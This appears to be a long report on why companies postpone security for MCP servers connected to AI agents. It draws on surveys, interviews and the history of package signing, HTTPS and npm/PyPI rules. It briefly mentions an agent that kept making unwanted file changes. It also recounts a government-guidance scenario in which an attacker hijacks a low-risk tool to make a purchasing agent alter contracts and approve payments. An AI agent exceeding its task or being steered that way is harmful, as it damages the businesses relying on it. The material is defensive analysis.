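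*How to Avoid Shadow MCP Servers in the Enterprise* (Doerrfeld, 2026) describes engineers who set up servers inside their coding tools and use them at once, without the usual approvals. It appeared on the blog of Zuplo, which sells a gateway for controlling such servers. Reco, another security vendor, collected usage data from 62 large companies between January and August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT*, approval rules worked for online services that companies bought, but employees got around them for smaller additions such as browser extensions.

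Reco concludes that 80 per cent of AI tools run without IT oversight. That figure doesn't show how many people use the tools or how much damage they could do. But a small tool can have a lot of access. Of 500 MCP servers that Reco analysed, 62 per cent could both read local data and reach the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* adds that agents often load MCP servers from marketplaces with no review step.

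### Who is supposed to check

Stacklok surveyed 300 senior technical leaders, most of them in the United States, in December 2025 for its report *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026*. Stacklok sells a platform for running MCP servers, but it published its questions. It asked respondents who primarily manages security and compliance for their company's MCP servers. The security team was the most common answer, at 38 per cent, followed by the AI or data platform team (28 per cent), the engineering team (20 per cent) and a business team (13 per cent). Only 1 per cent said that several teams shared the work with none mainly responsible.

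Almost every respondent could therefore name an owner, which counts against the idea that companies forget to appoint one. However, the survey didn't test whether colleagues at the same company would name the same team. In the order-database example, the security team might assume that the platform team checks new servers, while the platform team leaves it to the developers. For 61 per cent of respondents, the responsible team also builds or uses such tools. That team probably knows best what a server does, but it has to fit the security work around its own deadlines.

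Software signing, which lets others check who published a release and whether anyone has altered it, had similar problems. Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations. One participant had recently spoken to three teams and found three different signing processes. Another, who described signing as a very high priority, worked at a company where a senior executive had to vouch for each release and could be sued personally if the statement was wrong. This single case suggests that holding a named person liable can raise a measure's priority.

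Reviews can be slow even when someone is clearly responsible for them. Suppose one reviewer has four hours a week for new servers and needs two hours for each. If developers request three servers a week, the backlog grows by one a week, and after ten weeks a new request has to wait about five weeks for a server the developer could install in five minutes. Public figures on real waiting times are hard to find, but Doerrfeld gives avoiding red tape as one reason employees use unapproved technology. A slow review can therefore leave the security team aware of fewer tools than a quicker, less thorough one would.

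### Tools the security team doesn't know about

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82 per cent had discovered AI agents they hadn't known about, and 41 per cent had done so more than once. Yet 68 per cent were highly confident that they could see which agents their organisation was running. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

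The 82 per cent figure is hard to interpret as a measure of neglect, because a security team that searches carefully will find more unknown agents than one that never looks. The figure also covers only agents, not the servers they connect to. Still, the survey shows that high confidence in a list of agents is poor evidence that the list is complete.

Executives and employees can also have very different impressions of how AI is used at work. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* reports that 90 per cent of executives were confident their organisation could see its AI tools, while 52 per cent of employees admitted using them without approval. Okta, which sells systems for managing logins and permissions, surveyed 292 executives and a separate group of office workers, so the two percentages don't necessarily describe the same companies.

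An unknown tool may also stay in place after it is no longer needed. Only 21 per cent of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. If the developer in the example abandons the order reports, the scheduled job and the database key may remain. Nobody will replace the key or narrow its permissions if the security team doesn't know it exists.

### Twenty practitioners at eight companies

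The most detailed account of MCP inside companies comes from Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*. They interviewed 20 people, nine in financial technology and 11 at internet companies, for 90 to 120 minutes each. The participants included software architects, developers and business analysts.

Permissions were the main protection in both industries, but only 30 per cent of teams could set them separately for each operation. Most had two levels, administrator and regular user. An agent that only needs to read orders might therefore get the same access as an employee who can edit them. Only four participants (20 per cent) reported active defences, such as software that looks for injected prompts. One participant said the team relied on permissions and audit logs and had done little with encryption.

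The financial firms avoided all external connections because of privacy and compliance rules. They used MCP for internal work such as task management, and their staff reported almost no risk from outside. If the network blocks external connections, a malicious server can't send stolen data out, although it could still misuse the internal systems it can reach. Developers also don't have to judge each outside service. However, these firms gave up some useful tools. The internet companies used MCP to connect to outside services and faced more risk.

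Chen and colleagues asked participants which security technologies they used, but not why they lacked others. Their other answers suggest some possible reasons. Many participants had to build adapters because agent frameworks expected tools in different formats, and several said this took up a substantial part of their development time. All 20 said the hardest part of repairing a fault was finding it. A team in this position may put security off because it is still trying to get the tools to work. The researchers also found no industry guidelines on which measures to use, so each team had to choose its own.

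The twenty participants can't represent all companies, especially since they came from large employers such as HSBC and Huawei. Smaller companies may have fewer protections or fewer systems to protect.

### Deadlines and attention

Developers can leave out security even when they know about it and have just discussed it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them complete programming tasks with an AI assistant. The instructions didn't mention security, but each task involved it. One task was to write a feature that lets users update their profiles.

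None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, though one passage of the paper gives the number who didn't as 12. Only two noticed a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One saw that the assistant's code accepted the user ID in each request without checking it, so anybody could edit anybody else's profile. The other asked whether any security concerns remained, and the assistant added protection against attempts to overload the service. Years of experience didn't predict who would find a problem.

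Bappy and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to how AI assistants are designed and how companies adopt them, not to ignorance or carelessness among developers. The developer describes what the program should do and the assistant produces something that works, leaving security for the review. Connecting a server to an agent may encourage the same habit, because the developer wants an answer from the order database, and a server with a full-access key provides one.

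Several participants checked code less carefully when it was experimental or for internal use. That is reasonable if the code stays experimental, but a trial that becomes a daily service may never get a stricter review. One participant blamed pressure from above, saying that "many executives are really pushing it too much" without understanding the vulnerabilities.

Some developers had found their own ways to reduce the risk. One had removed an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made unwanted changes. Their employers had given them no guidance on these precautions, so the protection could easily disappear when a developer changed jobs.

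The study is only indirect evidence about agent tools, because the participants were writing code, not installing servers. They also knew the exercise was research, and one was satisfied with the result but said it wouldn't have been good enough at work. The assistant used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a newer model might add more protections without being asked.

### A benefit that nobody sees

When a security measure works, often nothing happens, so the company can't tell whether the measure stopped an attack or nobody attacked. A new feature, by contrast, gives the team something to show its manager on the day it is finished.

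The signing interviews show how a measure can continue without anyone relying on it. All 18 participants said that their organisations signed their final products, but only three reported checking the signatures on software from outside. One participant, whose team signed its code changes without really verifying the signatures, told Kalu and colleagues, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen." Two participants saw a lack of incentive from management as an obstacle, and one noted that customers weren't asking for signatures.

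Even after a failure, organisations didn't usually make lasting changes. The participants described 18 vulnerabilities, accidents and attacks. Their organisations fixed the immediate problem each time, but changed their general security process in only six cases and their signing practices in one. Signing wouldn't have prevented every failure, so one change in 18 cases isn't necessarily too few. But most of the participants were security specialists, and ordinary development teams might well have changed less.

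Official statistics show why a manager might expect little benefit from spending more on security. In its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked organisations about their most disruptive breach or attack of the past year. Businesses reported a median cost of £0, and the costliest 5 per cent of cases cost at least £4,000. Most of the attacks were phishing, and the survey could count only attacks that organisations had noticed, so these figures are weak evidence about losses from stolen agent credentials. But a manager whose previous incidents cost nothing is likely to enter a low chance of loss in the adoption rule.

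The Cloud Security Alliance's figures are far more alarming. In its survey, 65 per cent of respondents reported an incident involving an AI agent within a year, and 35 per cent cited financial losses as a result. All respondents who reported an incident said it had a material effect on the business. The difference may be partly due to the questions, since the British survey covered every kind of attack and this one covered agents. The figures also call for caution because the seller helped write the questionnaire.

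### Companies that do check

Some large organisations have become more careful. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64 per cent of respondents said their organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. The respondents were 804 executives, academics and cybersecurity leaders from 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. The 64 per cent includes 24 per cent whose organisations assess a tool only once, and a single assessment would miss any change made after approval.

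The British survey gives a much lower figure. Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24 per cent had security practices for it. Many of these businesses are very small, and those still considering AI may not need any practices yet. Only 15 per cent of all businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48 per cent of large businesses.

A written process may also miss a server on one developer's laptop. In Stacklok's survey, 62 per cent of respondents said they applied role-based permissions to MCP servers, about twice the share of teams with detailed permissions in the interviews by Chen and colleagues. The two figures are compatible, because a system whose only roles are "administrator" and "regular user" also has role-based permissions. In addition, 39 per cent of Stacklok's respondents had no hands-on experience with MCP servers, so some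 were probably describing company policy rather than settings they had checked.

Companies sometimes delay the tool instead of the security measure. Among Stacklok's respondents at software companies, 64 per cent said security concerns were blocking or slowing their use of MCP. But in a Deloitte survey described in Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work*, nearly three quarters of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years, while about a fifth had established rules for governing them. Waiting is justified if a company writes its rules during those two years, but a company that deploys first will have to apply the rules to tools its staff already depend on.

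### Good and poor reasons to wait

The same reason can be good for one server and poor for another.

| Reason for waiting | Good reason if | Poor reason if |
|---|---|---|
| It is only a trial | The trial is short and uses made-up data | Colleagues already rely on the server |
| It has no sensitive access | It handles public data and can't reach other credentials | It runs on a laptop that also holds company keys |
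| The standard is about to change | The change affects this measure and is only weeks away | The measure doesn't depend on the standard |
| Another team is responsible | That team has agreed to do the work | Nobody has asked that team |
| Nothing has gone wrong | The company has good records over a long period | The company wouldn't notice an attack |

A revision of MCP is due each March, so a developer about to build a login in February could sensibly wait a few weeks, provided the server stays off the internet in the meantime. The coming revision is no reason to leave a database key with full access, because the database, not MCP, sets the key's permissions.

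Waiting also makes security harder to add if people start to depend on the server. Adding security to a protocol already in use can disrupt older systems, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that continuing to support an insecure old version can give attackers a way in. A company has a similar problem on a smaller scale when it reduces the access granted by a key that several scheduled jobs share. Someone has to find the jobs, work out what access each one needs and repair any that stop working.

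### One hour now or four hours later

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company adds three servers a month for a year. Securing a server takes one hour at installation, or four hours at the end of the year, when people depend on it. The company would spend 36 hours securing all 36 servers as it installed them, or 144 hours if it waited.

But this assumes that the company keeps every server. If it abandons most of them, waiting can take less time, because nobody has to secure a server that has been removed. With *k* as the share of servers still in use at the end of the year, the comparison is:

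securing at once: 36 × 1 = 36 hours

waiting: 36 × *k* × 4 = 144*k* hours

Waiting takes less time if *k*, the share of servers the company keeps, is below 25 per cent. If *k* is 20 per cent, the work takes 28.8 hours and the company saves 7.2 hours, worth $720 at $100 an hour.

The company also has to count the risk of leaving the servers unprotected while it waits. Suppose it installs the servers at the start of each month and removes the abandoned ones after a month. The servers it keeps stay unprotected for an average of 6.5 months, which brings the total exposure to about 76 server-months. Waiting saves $720, so it is cheaper only if the measures would have prevented less than about $9.50 of expected loss per server per month. A 1 in 10,000 monthly chance of losing $100,000 is an expected loss of $10, which is above that threshold.

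If nobody removes the abandoned servers, the total exposure rises to 234 months, and the limit falls to about $3. Waiting therefore makes sense mainly when most trials fail, the servers can't reach anything valuable, and someone reliably removes the servers left over from failed trials.

The company could do better by running each trial for a month on made-up data and then securing only the servers it wants to keep. If securing each one still took an hour, the total would be 7.2 hours. But someone would have to recognise when a trial had ended. In the order-database example, it ended on the Wednesday, when the developer put in the real key.

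## What made similar measures spread in older software

Long before AI agents existed, many programmers and website owners put off simple security measures, such as signing package releases and encrypting web pages, for years. In some parts of the software world nearly everyone eventually adopted the measure, while in others hardly anyone did. Comparing these cases gives some evidence of what ends a delay.

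### Signing in four registries

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compares how often publishers sign their releases under different rules. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, has required signatures since 2005. In March 2018, PyPI's operators removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and in May 2023 they stopped accepting signatures. Docker Hub, a registry of container images, leaves signing optional but offers a built-in tool for it. Hugging Face, a registry of AI models, has no policy on signing.

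The data ran from 2015 to 2023 and covered projects with at least five versions. The table gives the results for 2023.

| Registry | Approach to signing | Share of items signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Discouraged, then withdrawn in May | 0.2% | 48.4% |
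| Hugging Face | No policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Nearly all publishers signed their packages when the registry required it, and almost none did otherwise. Some of Maven's few unsigned packages came from other registries, and Maven exempts those from its signing requirement.

But more than a quarter of Maven's signatures failed the check. Nearly all the failures involved the public key needed to verify the signature, often because the key had expired or the researchers couldn't find it. They counted a signature as invalid if its key had expired by the time of the study, even if the key was valid at signing. If they had rejected expired keys only when the key had already expired at signing, Maven's share of valid signatures would have risen from 72.9 per cent to roughly 85 per cent.

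Docker Hub's perfect score is partly due to its signing tool, which checks each signature as it creates it, so publishers can't upload a faulty one. Even so, 99 per cent of items had no signature. None of the four registries both required signatures and provided a tool like this. Schorlemmer and colleagues predict that signatures would be common and valid in a registry that did both.

One study compared daily signing rates before and after certain events, on the assumption that any effect would show within six months. PyPI's rate fell after a 2018 change to its website. Docker Hub's rate rose after a September 2019 update that showed users more information about each image, while the rates at PyPI and Maven did not change significantly.

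Publicity seemed to do very little. Schorlemmer and colleagues listed 12 attacks, government actions and new standards, looked for changes in signing after them and found none that stood out. They ran formal tests on two of the attacks. One was a break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019, after which more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts. The other was the December 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, one of the largest supply-chain attacks on record. Neither had a significant effect at the study's strict 1 per cent threshold, but some results would have passed the more common 5 per cent threshold, so the attacks may have had small effects.

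Projects that had signed once usually signed more often afterwards. On Docker Hub, the chance that an item had a signature was 2.5 per cent overall, but 88.3 per cent if the same project had signed before. On PyPI, the figures were 1.25 and 42.6 per cent. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that getting started is the main obstacle. But the few projects that sign at all may be unusually careful ones that would have kept signing however hard it was to start.

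### What a quasi-experiment can show

Schorlemmer and colleagues call their study a quasi-experiment because it compares groups of developers who already work under different registry rules. A true experiment would assign developers to registries at random, so that on average the groups differed only in the rules they faced. That was impossible here because Java developers use Maven and Python developers use PyPI. The study's conclusions therefore depend on the assumption that the groups would have behaved alike under the same rules.

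There are reasons to doubt this. Java packages may come more often from companies with staff to manage keys. Hugging Face has many academic users, who have little incentive to follow secure engineering practices, as Schorlemmer and colleagues acknowledge. Its users also sign individual changes to a model's files rather than finished packages. Maven's rule is ten years older than the data, so nobody can compare signing before and after it. Signing at PyPI was already declining before 2018. Docker Hub's signing rate also changed significantly after PyPI altered its website, although the two registries have no obvious connection, so something else may have affected both.

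These doubts matter most for the small changes over time and do much less to explain a gap between 97.1 per cent and 1 per cent or less. PyPI and Maven used the same signing technology, so its difficulty can't explain the difference between them.

### Attestations since 2024

PyPI replaced its old signatures with attestations in November 2024. These depend on trusted publishing, in which a project tells the registry which automated build system may release its packages. The build system then proves its identity for each release, so the project needn't store a long-lived token that a thief could copy. The official publishing tool creates the attestation automatically. Trail of Bits, which helped design the feature, wrote in *Attestations* (2024) that projects already using trusted publishing probably wouldn't have to change anything. PyPI also checks each attestation on upload and rejects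 any it can't verify, because many of the old signatures had turned out to be unverifiable (PyPI, 2024).

Signing became more common once a tool produced attestations automatically. Attestations accompanied 17 per cent of uploads in 2025, according to PyPI (2025), up from the 1.2 per cent of items that publishers signed between 2015 and 2023. A little over 20 per cent of uploads came through trusted publishing, so most publishers who had the automatic tool were producing attestations with it. The remaining uploads, nearly four fifths, came from people who hadn't switched to trusted publishing.

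The figure is much lower as a share of packages. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) checked the latest release of each package in npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io (the Rust registry) and found attestations for only 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages, depending on the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports far higher shares for npm, at 51.4 per cent of popular packages and 25.9 per cent of randomly chosen ones. But it included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and in one of its samples just 13.7 per cent of the random candidates qualified. Registries hold many abandoned packages, which will never get attestations. Attestations are fairly common among packages that people maintain and use, though their share is still well below the level Maven reached by requiring signatures.

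Solarin and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about comparing projects that adopt a measure with projects that don't. When they tried to rebuild packages from source code, packages with attestations matched the published version much more often than packages without them. But the match rate was almost as high when they rebuilt the same attested packages without using the attestations. The information in the attestations added at most 3.6 percentage points, and the rest of the advantage came from the habits of the projects that had chosen to adopt them.

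### What npm and PyPI now require

Both registries have moved from advising publishers to setting rules for them. Since 1 January 2024, PyPI has required every user to have two-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) to upload files or manage a project. PyPI (2024) calls trusted publishing the preferred way to upload but doesn't require it.

Even an operator with full control of a registry can take years to enforce a rule. In 2019, PyPI planned to stop accepting uploads made with only a password from accounts that had two-factor login. It began sending warnings in February 2022 and intended to enforce the rule six months later. Users raised valid concerns, and enforcement didn't begin until June 2023, according to PyPI (2023).

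GitHub, which runs npm, acted faster after the first Shai-Hulud worm in September 2025. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) proposed limiting publishers to three options: two-factor login, tokens that last seven days, or trusted publishing. In December, GitHub revoked all tokens of the oldest type, as its *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) explains. It also made two-factor login the default for new packages. But existing packages kept their settings, and new publishing tokens could last up to 90 days instead of the proposed seven.

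Automated systems can still use npm tokens that skip two-factor login. Since July 2026, these tokens have not been able to change who may publish a package, but they can still publish one. GitHub aims to end that in January 2027 (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). After that, a release made with such a token will wait until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login.

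GitHub has also changed the defaults for people who install packages. npm used to run any installation script a package contained, which let many worms run as soon as someone installed an infected package. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, runs these scripts only if the user has allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits by default until a release is three days old before proposing it, but still proposes security fixes at once.

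Waiting a short time before accepting new releases is an easy and effective default. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. Refusing releases less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41.

GitHub presents these changes as a response to the past year's attacks. This is consistent with the finding that attacks had no clear effect on signing, because signing depended on thousands of maintainers, who mostly carried on as before after reading about an attack. GitHub, as the operator, changed the rules for all of them.

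Registry rules mainly bind publishers. PyPI can refuse an upload that breaks its rules, but it doesn't require people who download packages to keep a lock file. After the LiteLLM attack, Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, advised users to pin their dependencies.

### How encryption became normal on the web

Bucknall and colleagues describe the history of HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that delivers web pages. The original, HTTP, had no encryption, so anyone controlling part of the network between a website and its visitor could read or alter pages. In the mid-1990s, the browser company Netscape developed a way to encrypt the connection. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets most internet standards, published its own version in 1999 and standardised HTTPS in 2000.

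Any website could have used HTTPS, but for years it was largely confined to financial transactions, where the payment-card industry required it. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller ones didn't support HTTPS at all.

A website owner who wanted HTTPS needed a certificate, a file in which a recognised authority confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. Certificates cost money, and even people with technical knowledge found them hard to install. A site worked well without one, and its owner lost almost nothing by not having it. Visitors bore most of the risk, and browsers did little to warn them.

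Three changes made HTTPS more common. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing free certificates and automated most of the installation. Browser makers started warning people when a site wasn't secure, so an owner who did nothing risked losing visitors. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

Because these changes overlapped, the history doesn't show how much each contributed. They also depended on one another. Browser makers could hardly have warned people about most of the web while certificates were expensive and hard to install. The warnings would have been constant, and owners of small sites would have had no easy way to remove them.

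### Why adding security later is harder

HTTPS was relatively easy to add late, because a site could switch without waiting for other sites. Other internet measures have needed more cooperation and spread more slowly. IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, became a standard in 1998 and now serves about half of internet users. DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, lets a computer check that it has the genuine address for a website name, and adoption is still below 10 per cent. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the delays to the burden on early adopters and to benefits that arrive only once many others have joined.

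Suppose 95 per cent of MCP servers support a new login rule, and each user has ten servers chosen at random (both figures are invented). The chance that all ten support the rule is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If a host refused the old method, about 40 per cent of its users would lose access to at least one server. Even if 99 per cent of servers supported the rule, about 10 per cent of users would. The host's maker might therefore keep accepting the old method, which would leave the remaining server operators with no pressing reason to change.

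npm had a problem of this kind in late 2025. GitHub had shut down an old way of logging in, found that this caused trouble for people using older versions of Yarn, another program for installing JavaScript packages, and temporarily brought it back. GitHub reduced the risk by making the restored login issue tokens that expire after two hours.

In their October 2026 paper, Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP and similar agent protocols face the same danger. A shared protocol becomes more useful but harder to change as more people adopt it. MCP had more than 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after its release, while the internet took around two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. If MCP's maintainers put off security while the protocol is growing this fast, they may have to add it when far more software depends on the insecure version.

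Bucknall and colleagues write that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP are present, but that they have not shown one already exists, and they call for studies to measure it. They also point out that the comparison with the early internet is imperfect, since that was a publicly funded project for a small group of researchers, whereas companies are building agent protocols for immediate commercial use.

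Bucknall and colleagues' argument already has some support, since MCP's maintainers kept the flawed automatic registration of applications as a fallback so that older software would continue to work. But they also suggest treating the internet's difficulties as a minimum for what agent protocols could face, which seems too strong. A few companies make the most popular hosts and can update them for millions of users. MCP's maintainers have a timetable for removing old features, and coding agents can do part of the conversion. Many servers are also short-lived, and those that have been abandoned don't need converting.

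The argument that MCP's growth excuses delay also applies only to measures that several parties have to support, such as logins and signed definitions. A company can narrow the permissions on a database key or install from a lock file without waiting for anyone else. A host maker can compare tool definitions with approved copies without any change to the servers.

### What carries over to agent tools

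The table shows how the methods that worked elsewhere might apply to agent tools. Bucknall and colleagues proposed the free scanning, warnings and purchasing rules.

| Method | Older example | Possible use for agent tools | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry rule | Maven requires signatures; PyPI requires two-factor login | List a remote server only if it has a login or is declared public | Users can connect to servers that aren't listed |
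| Safer default | npm 12 doesn't run installation scripts | Hosts withhold a changed tool until someone approves it | Most changes are harmless |
| Free, automatic tool | Let's Encrypt; PyPI's attestations | Software kits set up logins; free services scan servers | Scanners raise many false alarms |
| Visible warning | Browsers warn about unencrypted sites | Hosts warn about unverified servers | Users stop reading frequent warnings |
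| Buyer's rule | US federal websites had to support HTTPS | Agencies and large companies accept only certified servers | Many servers are free and have no seller |

Defaults would probably transfer best to MCP, since one change to its official software kits could reach many applications. Free tools also transfer, but with the limitation seen at Docker Hub, where a good tool alone led very few people to sign. As Bucknall and colleagues note, though, none of these methods can spread a protection that the protocol doesn't yet define, and MCP still lacks many of the protections it needs.

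Registry rules fit less well because they apply at publication. npm scans a package's files for malware before making it available, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes a rule that stops an attacker from adding a malicious file to an old, trusted release. A remote MCP server can change without uploading anything for a registry to examine, and a package's attestation doesn't cover text that a server sends later. The official registry could ask publishers to submit their full tool definitions with each version, but hosts would still have to compare them with what the server sends.

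Checks that compare the new with the old have caused problems in older software. Santos-Grueiro mentions HPKP, a web standard that let a website tell browsers to accept only certain encryption keys. Few sites used it, and many of those made mistakes. A site that changed its keys could lock out its own visitors, and Google eventually removed HPKP from Chrome. Problems caused by pinning a tool definition are easier to fix, because a reviewer can approve the new text within minutes, but somebody has to be available to do so.

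His main subject, a closer parallel, is an optional setting in pnpm, another program for installing npm packages. Since November 2025, the setting has blocked any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. In his tests, it blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. Fourteen of those failures were caused by a single release, a security fix for semver, which many other packages depend on. A maintainer had published the fix by hand instead of through the project's usual build system.

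People responded by making exceptions. Of 4,516 public code repositories that had turned the setting on, 37.1 per cent exempted at least one release. Most exempted only an exact version, which is fairly safe, but 290 exempted a whole package. Exempting all of Axios would have let in both the maintainers' hand-published version 0.30.3 and the attacker's version 0.30.4. A host that pins tool definitions by default should therefore let users approve one specific change without trusting everything the server sends afterwards.

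MCP's fast growth could also help safer defaults spread. GitHub made two-factor login the default only for new npm packages, which left many old ones unchanged. But in a fast-growing registry, new entries soon outnumber old ones. If the number of servers doubles in a year and every new one starts with a safer default, half of all servers will have it by the end of the year, even if no existing server changes. If the number triples, two thirds will have it. Most people may still use the older servers, so host makers would need to deal with the most popular of those individually.

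## How an organisation can keep the measures in place

A company can't control when host makers and registries will adopt safer defaults, but it can change its own routines. Someone has to be responsible for each tool, the upkeep has to be small enough to get done, and a decision to postpone a measure needs an end date. The evidence for practices that achieve this is mostly indirect, since no published study compares companies that follow them with companies that don't.

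### An inventory with named owners

A developer's trial can turn into daily use without anyone deciding whether the tool is safe. With an inventory, a particular person is responsible for that decision. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends recording each tool's version, patch history and known security problems. Microsoft wants every third-party server to have a documented owner before it goes into production.

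Thoughtworks argues that the team using a tool should manage its everyday risks, even if a central security team has approved it. One person, with a deputy, should be responsible for this, because members of a team can each assume that a colleague is checking.

Asking employees which tools they use will miss the ones they have forgotten. The NSA recommends regular network scans for unauthorised servers and for servers that don't require a login. But a network scan won't find a local server that communicates only with the host on the same machine, so the company also has to search the hosts' configuration files. For 20 servers, the first search might take six hours and each monthly repeat one hour (both figures are assumptions).

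The evidence for naming owners comes partly from the software-signing interviews, in which only one company made an executive answerable for each release. Inventories fail when people trust an incomplete list, and the Cloud Security Alliance's survey suggests that many companies do this.

### Tiers based on access

If every server needs the same reviews, a busy team may review none of them. Sorting servers into tiers lets the team spend most of its time on the few that could do serious harm. Sorting takes a few minutes per server, and the hours it saves are easy to calculate, but nobody has measured whether it prevents attacks.

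The tier should depend on what the server's credentials and machine can reach, not on what the tool is for. The NSA describes how a simple weather server, deployed without restrictions, might later process sensitive data about people at a location. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical company that checks a purchasing agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker later takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Someone should therefore reconsider the tier whenever a server gets a new key or connection.

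### A catalogue that saves developers time

Developers get around reviews that take weeks. An internal catalogue can make the approved route faster than the unapproved one. Each entry would contain a reviewed server, its lock file, instructions for getting a restricted key and a ready-to-copy start command. If setting up a server takes one minute from the catalogue and five from a public page, developers have a reason to use the catalogue even if they never think about security.

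Errico and colleagues recommend repeating the full review, including code and dependency checks, whenever a server in the catalogue is updated. If a company has 20 servers that are each updated monthly, and each review takes two hours, that would take 40 hours a month. Developers could respond to the delay by going back to the public registries. The company could instead reserve full reviews for servers that can change production systems (the live systems its business depends on) and check only the changes to the rest.

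A gateway can enforce the catalogue by checking all tool traffic, but Errico and colleagues point out that it adds delay, needs staff and can become a single point of failure. The company also has to decide whether tool calls should stop or go through unchecked when the gateway is down.

The NSA suggests using the MCP Registry service to list servers for internal use, although the registry's maintainers don't support private copies of the software. For 20 servers, a shared folder of approved configuration files would probably be enough. Docker Hub's experience with signing suggests that a convenient tool changes little by itself, so the company should also block unapproved servers once the approved ones cover what people need.

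### Routine updates and urgent fixes

Updates are easy to postpone if they have no fixed date. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* recommends doing routine updates less often while letting security fixes through at once. This works only if the dependency graph, alerts and security updates are turned on in Dependabot. A company that slows its routine updates without checking these settings may miss urgent fixes.

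An organisation should use the fast route when a security advisory has been published, not just because the publisher calls a release urgent. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over the publisher's account could skip the normal checks by calling a release urgent. Zorz's account of nightly vulnerability checks and next-morning updates shows that a demanding schedule is possible, at least for the person who maintains the servers. For a discontinued server, the fast route means replacing it or switching it off.

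### Waiting before accepting new releases

A waiting period gives other people time to find a malicious release before the company installs it. It takes minutes to set up and needs almost no work afterwards. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, lists seven package tools, including npm and pip, that added or improved such a setting between September 2025 and February 2026.

Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, reports that the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks from 2024 and 2025, and that in eight of them the attackers were stopped in less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which many malicious releases lasted only hours. GitHub chose three days as Dependabot's default delay for updates because that outlasts most such attacks without holding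 updates back for long.

These lists over-represent attacks on popular packages, which many people examine. An obscure MCP server may get much less attention. A seven-day wait on the malicious Postmark release of 17 September 2025 would have ended on 24 September, the day before Koi published its warning. GitHub also acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems.

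In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied 1,462 popular code repositories that used Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, before the three-day default, 135 of them (9.2 per cent) added a wait, usually of seven days. None had dropped it entirely by the end of the study, but many had adopted it only in its last two months.

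Automated warnings seem to have helped. Of the 75 repositories that added a wait purely for security, 43 did so after a warning from a program that checks for insecure settings. A company could use a similar check to flag start commands that don't specify an exact version. It should also test that the wait works, because one repository's setting was misspelled and had no effect.

#### What happens if everyone waits

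Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait to install new releases are using everyone else as unpaid testers. If everybody waited, a malicious release might go unnoticed until the wait was over. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports Woodruff's reply that security companies have a financial incentive to find malware quickly, and that some people will always install new releases at once.

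Past attacks partly support both sides. Desimone's tool caught the hijacked Axios release without needing a victim, but the LiteLLM attack was discovered only because victims' machines crashed. Datadog, a security company that makes a package scanner, says automated detection tools work only if they have rules for the signs a particular attacker leaves.

A simple model shows how much waiting would delay discovery if only victims found attacks. Suppose discovery takes *T* hours when everyone installs immediately. If a share *w* of users waits, installations happen at only 1 − *w* of the original rate, so discovery takes *T* / (1 − *w*) hours. A wait of *D* hours still protects the people who use it if:

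*w* < 1 − *T* / *D*

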